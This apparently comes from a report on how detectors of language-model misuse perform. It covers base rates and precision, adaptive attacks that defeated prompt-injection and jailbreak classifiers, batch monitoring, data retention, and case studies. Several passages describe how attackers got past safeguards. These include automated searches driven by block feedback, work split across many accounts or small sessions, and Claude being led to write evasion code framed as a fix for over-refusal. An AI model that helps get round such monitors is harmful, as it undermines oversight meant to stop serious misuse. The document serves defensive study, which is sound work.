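Flagging unfamiliar addresses had worked only because the simulated traffic varied so little. The attack-free training traffic contained 29 outside addresses, so an unfamiliar one was usually an attacker's, whereas the university server's traffic contained 24,924. Another version of the detector checked a counter that every packet carries. In the simulation, many attack packets had a value one lower than harmless packets did, probably because the laboratory had generated them on a different machine. This version caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms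 on the simulated traffic, but only 5 attacks with 43 false alarms when real traffic was mixed in.

A more sophisticated detector could have learned the same clues without its developers noticing. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described the data as widely used despite its known artifacts. Better test data was hard to get, and Help Net Security's *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* describes systems that were becoming ubiquitous while nobody had a rigorous way to measure how well they worked.

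Realistic traffic would have solved only part of the problem. Most of the attacks in the evaluations came from existing scripts and programs, which didn't change their approach after failing the way a real attacker could. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham had shown in 1998 that an attacker could exploit differences in how a detector and its target processed the same traffic. A few years later, other researchers developed mimicry attacks, which disguise an intrusion as normal behavior.

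### Similar flaws in tests of jailbreak detectors

Detectors for language models can learn the quirks of their test data too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained activation probes for four open models on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, then tested the probes in two ways. The usual method holds back some prompts from every collection, so the probe has already seen others from the same source. The stricter method holds back a whole collection. The probes scored a malicious prompt above a harmless one 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points more often under the usual method than under the stricter one.

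Between 28% and 44% of the internal features that mattered most to the probes were shortcuts that depended on particular collections. The problem is milder than the one Mahoney and Chan found, since the probes kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. But a company still shouldn't expect the published accuracy on its own traffic, even if no one tries to evade the detector.

The choice of attack can matter even more than the choice of data. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a filter that flags improbable text blocked all 100 prompts from one class of attack and none of the 100 from another, at the same threshold. The average detection rate of 50% would hide this difference.

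Researchers still commonly present new detectors by testing them on lists of attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), for instance, reports an overall detection rate of 93.9% on the open model ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for the strongest rival, and a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on one set of harmless prompts. These figures are useful for comparing detectors on the listed attacks, but they don't measure how many attacks the detector would catch after attackers had spent a week trying to evade it.

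### Twelve defenses retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defenses for language models using attacks that adapted to the defense. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Carlini had done something similar for image recognition in 2017, when he and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images.

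Only four of the twelve defenses were detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The rest relied on protective wording in the prompt, extra training of the model, or checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The headline result therefore covers several different kinds of defense.

Nasr and colleagues tested all four detectors against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as a calendar entry. The main attack was an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. It had access to the model's output, whether the detector had flagged the attempt, and the detector's confidence score. The table shows the results with each detector guarding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a column for the adaptive attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

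| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |

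PIGuard fits the pessimists' account best. It stopped the fixed attack every time and the adaptive one less than a third of the time. PromptGuard and Model Armor fit it less well, because they rarely stopped even the fixed attack. Each detector made the attacker's search somewhat longer, but even against PIGuard, the median was only 46 queries in scenarios where the search succeeded. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks the model completed by about half.

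People did better than the automated search. The team ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the paper's subtitle might suggest. Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful injections don't look harmful, so a detector could catch them only by flagging a lot of innocent text as well. An instruction to send an email, for example, is harmful only if the wrong person gave it. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asked for them, and they must appear in some form in the model's answer for the attacker to use them, so an output or exchange classifier can look for them there. The study did include defenses against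 jailbreaks, and its attack on one of them, Circuit Breakers, succeeded every time, but that defense changes the model's training and isn't a detector.

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks got past combinations of guardrails. Their table of results gives no figures for two detectors together, but it does include detectors in front of MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. With PIGuard in front, the search succeeded in 61% of scenarios against the original Llama and 64% against MetaSecAlign. With Model Armor, it succeeded in 82% against both. Adding the model's training as a second layer raised the median number of queries from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 22 to 70 with Model Armor, but it didn't reduce the number of successful attacks. This is close to what pessimists predict.

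*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered defense against jailbreaks, of the general kind that Anthropic and OpenAI use. According to the published version (2026), the defense's input and output classifiers stopped every fixed attack on a set of questions about catastrophic misuse, but an adaptive attacker who could query the defense without seeing inside it succeeded 71% of the time.

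### From research systems to production

Developers can reply that most of these defenses were single research systems, though one of the detectors, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. Their stronger reply is that a production service has several layers and can ban accounts. The automated search and the people in the competition could fail hundreds of times without consequences. When PromptGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of the attempts people submitted succeeded, which means roughly 75 to 100 attempts for each success. On a real service, batch-level monitoring could detect that many failures from one account, provided the detectors flagged enough of them.

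Anthropic's production system also seems to have been much harder to break. Its red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, while the successful searches against the four detectors typically needed a few dozen queries each. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's attackers needed one approach that worked on most of the test questions and had no program to read the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Still, the difference is several thousandfold, so it would be a mistake to apply the success rates from *The Attacker Moves Second* to a production system.

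Production layers may also be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, since experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade. Account bans do little to stop attackers who practice elsewhere. In a second test in *STACK*, an attack developed without access to the target pipeline succeeded 33% of the time. That is less than half the rate with access, but an attacker who prepares this way leaves the company few failed requests to notice.

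## The case that detectors buy time and evidence, not prevention

A third view shares much of the pessimists' argument. It holds that a determined attacker can evade any detector but has to search for a way to do it, which takes time and usually produces failed attempts that the company can see. If the company responds by banning accounts, retraining a detector or warning other companies, it may stop the attacker before they get much use out of the attack. Detectors are then worth having even though they can't prevent misuse on their own. If nobody responds, the attacker can keep searching until they succeed.

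Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the day it took the model offline, said that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The website Anti-Abuse, summarizing the launch announcement, describes the goal as making any remaining bypass slow and expensive enough for Anthropic to detect it before many people use it.

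### An automated search against two companies' classifiers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body whose researchers attack AI companies' safeguards to help improve them. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search's only feedback from each attempt was whether the classifier had blocked it.

The search got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries, which cost about $210. The researchers then asked dangerous biology questions that the search had not used, and graded the answers on whether they contained specific technical details. Answers from Anthropic's system scored 25.5% on average, which rose to 68% with some basic prompting. Answers from OpenAI's scored about 76%.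 Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded in the same setting.

These query costs are trivial, so the larger obstacle to such an attack is expertise. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

The other obstacle is the number of queries. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. Its result shows that these classifiers can't stop such a search by themselves, but an outsider might have been banned before finishing one on the live service.

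The search also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' trained refusals, the researchers used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and they report that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. The attack therefore evaded all the layers together, but the researchers developed it by beating one layer at a time.

Because the method is general, UK AISI thinks improving the classifiers may not be enough to defend against it. The institute recommends batch-level monitoring and layered defenses with no single point of failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against this particular method.

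### Counting flags across many requests

Batch-level monitoring can make a weak detector useful. Suppose a detector flags only 5% of an attacker's attempts. It would rarely stop any single attempt, but 200 attempts would trigger 10 flags on average, with about a 97% chance of at least five.

Harmless accounts should collect far fewer. The flag rate of Anthropic's January 2026 system was 0.05%, so a harmless account that makes 1,000 requests expects 0.5 flags. If each flag were independent of the others, the chance of five or more would be

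1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0208 + 0.0026) ≈ 0.00017

where the terms in the second bracket correspond to zero, one, two, three and four flags. That is about one harmless account in 6,000. A company could reasonably have someone look at every account that reached five.

But flags are not independent, because they depend on people's work. A biologist who studies viruses asks about them every day, and whatever set off the detector one day will probably set it off again the next. Programmers can have the same problem. Anthropic said after retraining Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 that the new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

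Suppose instead that 1% of the harmless accounts belong to biologists, and the detector flags 2.5% of their requests but only about 0.025% of everyone else's. The overall flag rate is still 0.05%, but each biologist will average 25 flags in 1,000 requests, and nearly all of them will reach the threshold of five. About one harmless account in 100 will therefore cross it, almost 60 times as many as before. Comparing biologists only with other biologists would reduce these false alarms, but it would also make a biologist with bad intentions harder to notice.

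The flags an attacker triggers are not independent either. Someone still searching for a jailbreak fails often and triggers many flags, but the flags may stop once the search succeeds. Counting flags therefore works well for detecting the search but poorly for detecting later use of the jailbreak.

UK AISI's search would have been very easy to notice. Even if Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only one query in a hundred, 660,000 queries would have produced 6,600 flags, compared with about 330 from the same number of harmless requests.

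### Alert correlation

Security teams have long used a similar method, alert correlation, to interpret alerts from intrusion detection systems. Software groups alerts that involve the same address or computer, or that fit the usual stages of an attack. A network scan, a series of failed logins, a successful login and a large data transfer could each be harmless, but if all four involve the same outside address within an hour, an analyst should look at them.

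Anthropic makes almost the same argument about language models in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, so the company needs to store data long enough for it to be "correlated across time and accounts."

The comparison is imperfect. An intruder on a network usually has to get in, gain more access and then move between computers, so the alerts tend to follow a recognizable order, but someone misusing a language model can ask questions in almost any order. A security team can also examine a computer afterward to see whether an attacker controlled it, whereas an AI company seldom learns what a user did with an answer. The AI company has one large advantage because it can read the whole exchange if it keeps it, while a network detector often can't read traffic because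 much of it is encrypted.

In both fields, correlation can only combine what somebody recorded. If an attack gets past every detector, there are no flags to combine, and the company can find it only by going back through traffic that looked harmless at the time, which is the main reason to store that traffic.

### Keeping data for 30 days

Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for its most capable models from June 9, 2026, and the company now keeps prompts and answers from those models for 30 days. Some attacks are hard to recognize from a single request, and the company gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become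 visible only across many requests.

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and the company logs each access in a record the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If someone works slowly enough and nothing they do early on is flagged, the record of those early steps could therefore be deleted before they finish.

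Businesses objected because banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see their information, and some could not easily use a model whose provider kept that information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned its business readers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. This is a drawback of the third view, which relies on records of what everyone does, including the great majority who do nothing wrong.

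In response, Anthropic announced in September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, that businesses could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for signs of serious misuse over a rolling period, but send any flags to the customer. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

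According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, nobody at Anthropic reads these flags, so the customer must find people to handle them. This recreates the shortage of analysts that limited intrusion detection. The arrangement makes sense when an employee misuses the model or a thief steals the customer's login details, because the customer wants to know and can act. It is much less useful when the customer's managers are behind the misuse, since they receive the warning.

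The new system was not yet ready for everyone when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day rule as the default, but lets eligible businesses use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for a limited time. The real-time classifiers still apply to those businesses, but without the stored record that this view depends on when the classifiers fail.

### Suspected weapons research on Anthropic's service

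Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the best public evidence of what companies can learn from a flag. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange associated with requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute.

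The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised its traffic as American and used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

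The operator was back within days. The platform's developers then rerouted biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. One blocked request therefore produced a lot of evidence, but acting on it delayed the operator only briefly.

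It is also unclear what Anthropic disrupted. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The same experiments could help develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help with data and study design. If that is right, "not prevention" slightly understates what the detectors did, because they kept the researcher from getting better help. Anthropic still took weeks to find the work done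 with the weaker models.

In the other three cases, the classifiers stopped little or nothing. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Investigators linked the reseller's account to a group of banned accounts through shared internet proxies, not the content of the conversations. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

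Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Batch-level monitoring can reduce the traffic that people need to examine, but someone still has to judge what is left.

None of these cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they don't test how well the 30-day rule works. They are also only the cases that Anthropic noticed, and nobody knows how many it missed.

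### Spreading the activity over many accounts

Banning an account achieves little if the attacker can easily get another. According to Anthropic, some resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Others use keys stolen from legitimate customers. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so a monitor would have attributed the activity to the victim.

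Dividing a project into small pieces can help an attacker too. An Iranian group used free accounts in 16 organizations to build malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller sessions. In a dating fraud with more than 4,700 invented personas, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and only the pattern across conversations showed what the operator was doing.

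Resellers create the opposite problem, because one account can contain many people's requests. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The number of flags on that account would be weak evidence about any one customer.

A large search is still hard to hide just by dividing it among accounts. If someone split 660,000 queries across 1,000 accounts and the detector flagged 1% of them, each account would average almost seven flags, compared with an expected 0.3 for a harmless account with the same number of queries. The provider can also link accounts through shared payment details, internet addresses or similar text, but it has to do so quickly. Anthropic describes an AI company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to extract Claude's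 private reasoning. Most failed, but some worked, and the company used those techniques in a larger operation.

### When someone reuses a jailbreak

All of this concerns the search for a jailbreak. Once a universal jailbreak works, it may need only one request per question, so ten questions might take ten requests and produce no flags. Someone other than the finder may also use it. The same is true if the attacker developed the jailbreak elsewhere, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their second test. Making a jailbreak hard to find therefore helps only while the finder keeps it private, or until the company fixes it.

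A draft scale that Anthropic published for cybersecurity jailbreaks treats finding and using a jailbreak as separate matters. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that he or she already has.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
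- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always calculated as CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if the problem has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

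A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would be rated CJS-0.

Discoverability can change much faster, and in the other direction. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on this criterion, while a public one gets the full score. Posting a jailbreak online could therefore make it much more dangerous.

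How much a company gains from secrecy depends on how fast it can respond. Anthropic plans to have staff monitoring its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours, and to start temporary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. After the report from Amazon's researchers, it had a new classifier ready within about two and a half weeks that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that period, so nobody could use the technique on it while Anthropic worked, an advantage the company won't usually have.

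The value of the delay also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a few answers about a pathogen could get them in an hour, and a later ban can't take them back. A long hacking campaign needs continued access, so a ban can do more to interrupt it, but parts of it can be quick. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

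Even a slow project can reach the point where it no longer needs the model before its users are banned. A group in Yemen used Claude over many sessions to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, and Anthropic eventually banned its accounts, but by then the group had built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude.

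## How many alarms are false when misuse is rare

A company that bans accounts based on a detector's flags needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. This probability, called the detector's precision, can be very low even if the detector makes few mistakes, because almost everyone it checks is innocent.

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of all exchanges, a share b × d is misuse that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless but flagged anyway. Dividing the flagged misuse by everything flagged gives the precision:

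precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given misuse into the probability of misuse given a flag. When the misuse rate b is small, 1 − b is close to 1, so there are about b × d ÷ f real alarms for every false one. Raising the detection rate d from 50% to 100% only doubles that ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate f to a hundredth of its value multiplies it by 100.

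Stefan Axelsson illustrated the rule with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but 9,999 healthy people also test positive. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

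### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed attacks do. He published a fuller version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and about as many users, whose logs produce a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Twenty records in a million therefore come from intrusions, and b is 0.00002. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. His formula then gives these results:

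| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the system detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches all misuse can raise false alarms on only about 1 in 50,000 harmless events. If it catches 70% of misuse, the limit is about 1 in 71,000. A detector that correctly ignored 99.9% of harmless events would raise 50 false alarms for every real one.

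Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of people who ran power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He added that security experts had long known an intruder should try to get around an alarm system during a building's normal operation, because staff who are used to false alarms will probably respond less carefully if the intruder accidentally sets it off.

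He then compared published results with a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors in a 1993 study had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few systems came close, including the best one in the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, although its false-alarm rate was measured on the simulated traffic that McHugh later criticized.

Axelsson's assumptions were his own estimates, and he called for someone to measure the real values. He also pointed out that the result depends on what counts as one event. Both problems apply to language models, because a company can count messages, conversations or accounts, and doesn't know how many of each involve misuse.

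### What later work found

Erbacher revisited the calculation in 2022 and estimated that false-alarm rates had improved at most tenfold in nearly twenty years. The volume of data had grown by much more than that, so analysts would face more false alarms. He also found that researchers used the term "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some used it for the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different from the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. The invented detector at the start of this report raised 189 flags, 99 of them on the 9,900 harmless requests, so the first share is 52% and the second is 1%.

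Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that 10% clearly committed the base-rate fallacy. Yet 77% of the papers' authors who answered their survey agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research. The gap may be partly because they counted unsuitable performance measures as a separate problem, which they found at least partly present in more than half of the papers. A paper that never reports precision can avoid misinterpreting it but still give readers much too favorable an impression.

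In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained models to recognize commands that misuse programs built into Windows. The models averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing and caught all 83 malicious commands in a trial where Windows Defender caught eight, although some of the 83 came from the training data. On live commands from many computers, the models produced far more false alarms than expected, and Stamp attributed this to the base rate. Stamp recommends not using such detectors to generate alerts directly, or at least filtering out known harmless commands first.

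### The same calculation for a language model

For live traffic, companies often report a flag rate instead of a false-alarm rate. The flag rate is the whole bottom half of the formula, so

precision = base rate × detection rate ÷ flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the detectors scored real exchanges without stopping them. At that rate, 10 million exchanges produce 5,000 flags. The table shows what three possible base rates of misuse would mean if the system detected 90% of misuse. The base rates and the 90% are assumptions.

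| Assumed base rate | Misuse in 10 million exchanges | Misuse flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 4,991 | 0.18% (about 1 in 560) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,910 | 1.8% (about 1 in 56) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,100 | 18% |

At a base rate of one in a million, even a detector that caught all misuse would do little better, with 499 false flags for every real one. For half the flags to be real at that base rate, the system would have to flag only about 0.00018% of traffic, nearly 280 times less than it did.

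The flag rate also limits how common misuse can be. If the system detects 90% of misuse, then misuse can't exceed about one exchange in 1,800, because otherwise there would be more than 5,000 flags. If attackers have learned to evade the system and it detects only 10%, misuse could be as common as about one exchange in 200 without producing more flags. The low flag rate is therefore good evidence that the system rarely flags ordinary users, but weak evidence that misuse is rare.

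Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably grow more slowly. The same trend applies to a popular model, because each new customer who only wants help with email lowers the base rate of misuse, which lowers the precision of a detector even if it hasn't changed.

### Looking for a real base rate

Cunningham and colleagues don't give a base rate. The closest thing to a published estimate comes from a review Anthropic ran after a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and logging of flagged biology content for people working for Anthropic's contractors. To find out what had gotten through, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything those people had sent.

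Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

If the review missed nothing, zero cases in 133 million chats would make a true rate above about one in 44 million unlikely, because at that rate there would be three cases on average and only a 5% chance of none. But contractors use the model for assigned work, and a company knows who they are, whereas the general public includes people with very different aims. The review shows that a base rate of one in a million is not absurdly low for a narrow and extreme danger. Because it covered only biology, it is weak evidence about the rate of cyberattacks, which many more people have the skill and motive to attempt.

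The review also illustrates the precision problem. After Anthropic excluded flags involving its own staff and the red-teamers, 62 of Claude's flags remained, and none led to a clear case of misuse.

### A detector with 93.4% accuracy

Published detectors often look much better than these calculations suggest, because their test data contains far more attacks than real traffic does. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.4% accuracy and 96.5% specificity for a fast text classifier meant to screen prompts early in a layered defense.

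The classifier blocked 96.5% of attacks, but it also blocked 13% of harmless prompts. The paper calls the 96.5% figure specificity because it treats a harmless prompt as the "positive" case. Specificity normally means the share of harmless cases that a detector leaves alone, so a reader might wrongly infer a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

False positives lower precision only slightly on the paper's data, because about two thirds of the prompts are attacks. About 94% of the prompts that the classifier blocked were attacks. If it screened 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 were misuse, it would block 965 of the 1,000 and about 1.3 million harmless exchanges, so only about one block in 1,340 would be correct. If one exchange in a million were misuse, about one block in 134,000 would be correct.

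Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when misuse is rare, because it mostly reflects correct decisions about harmless traffic. On realistic traffic, with one misuse in 10,000 exchanges, the classifier's accuracy would fall to about 87%. Rao and colleagues compared it with ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, whose accuracy was only 35.1% on their data because it blocked fewer than one attack in 20. On the realistic traffic, ShieldGemma's accuracy would be about 98% because it rarely blocks anything. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. Erbacher considers accuracy completely irrelevant to intrusion detection for the same reason.

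The 13% might also be optimistic, because Rao and colleagues removed harmless prompts that could plausibly resemble attacks, and real users send plenty of those. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. It tested four detectors that use a model's internal state, including an activation probe, on four open models. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, one of the detectors flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

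Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rates back near the target, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, no detector on any model caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve types. These were published attacks that had not been adapted to the detectors. If one exchange in 10,000 were misuse, about one in 240 flags would be correct even with the best result.

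Reported precision can mislead when attacks are more common in the test data than in real use. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5%, which the paper presents as evidence that the detector is ready for production. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.75%.

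This kind of test data is common. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Where the test data included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations checked how the results would change if attacks were rarer.

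### What a first stage adds

An escalation cascade makes the second detector's job easier by removing most of the harmless traffic. Suppose again that 10 million exchanges include 1,000 of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues' first stage passes on 5.5% of traffic. If we assume it passes on 95% of the misuse, the second stage receives 550,000 exchanges, of which 950 are misuse. Misuse rises from one exchange in 10,000 to about one in 580, making it about 17 times as common (0.95 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 17.3).

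This lets the second stage have a much higher false-alarm rate than a single detector that examines all the traffic. To produce the 900 correct flags and 4,100 false ones in the earlier table, the second stage can wrongly flag 0.75% of the harmless exchanges it receives, while a single detector could wrongly flag only 0.041%. A rate of 0.75% is still demanding, but it is about 18 times higher and therefore much easier to achieve.

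Even with the cascade, 82% of the final flags in this example are false, because the precision of the whole system depends on its overall detection and flag rates. The 17-fold gain is a way of reaching a flag rate as low as 0.05%, so multiplying the final precision by 17 would count the gain twice.

The second stage also gets the hardest harmless exchanges, because those are the ones the first stage flags. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic would therefore be too low. Abbasi and colleagues found that, with attacks at 2% of cases, changing only the proportion of difficult harmless examples moved one detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

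How much the first stage reduces false alarms depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. A second detector working alone might wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless traffic. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first stage's, the cascade would wrongly flag only about 0.0055%. But if the first stage passed on every harmless exchange that the second wrongly flags, the cascade would still wrongly flag 0.1%. It would save computing power but lose 5% of the misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found a relatively low correlation between their probe and their text classifier, but they measured it on attempted jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the two make the same mistakes on harmless requests.

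### Blocking, banning and reporting

Axelsson set a limit on false alarms because people have to investigate the alarms. Nobody has to investigate an automatic refusal, so a detector that only blocks answers can work with much lower precision.

Blocking is worthwhile if the correct blocks prevent more harm in total than the needless refusals cause. If only one flag in 560 is correct, stopping one real case of misuse has to justify about 560 needless refusals. It clearly does for serious help with a biological weapon, provided that the block really stops the attacker. A fallback reduces the harm of a false flag, since the innocent user still gets an answer. Stopping a request that could lead to only minor harm would not justify 560 refusals. The burden on users and the workload of reviewers also grow quickly once a detector covers a broad subject, even if each refusal does little harm.

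Banning is different, because a ban takes away everything the person uses the model for. Suppose the company banned people after a single flag, and every flag in the earlier table came from a different person. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it would ban 4,100 innocent people and 900 who were misusing the model. At one in a million, it would ban 4,991 innocent people and nine who were misusing it.

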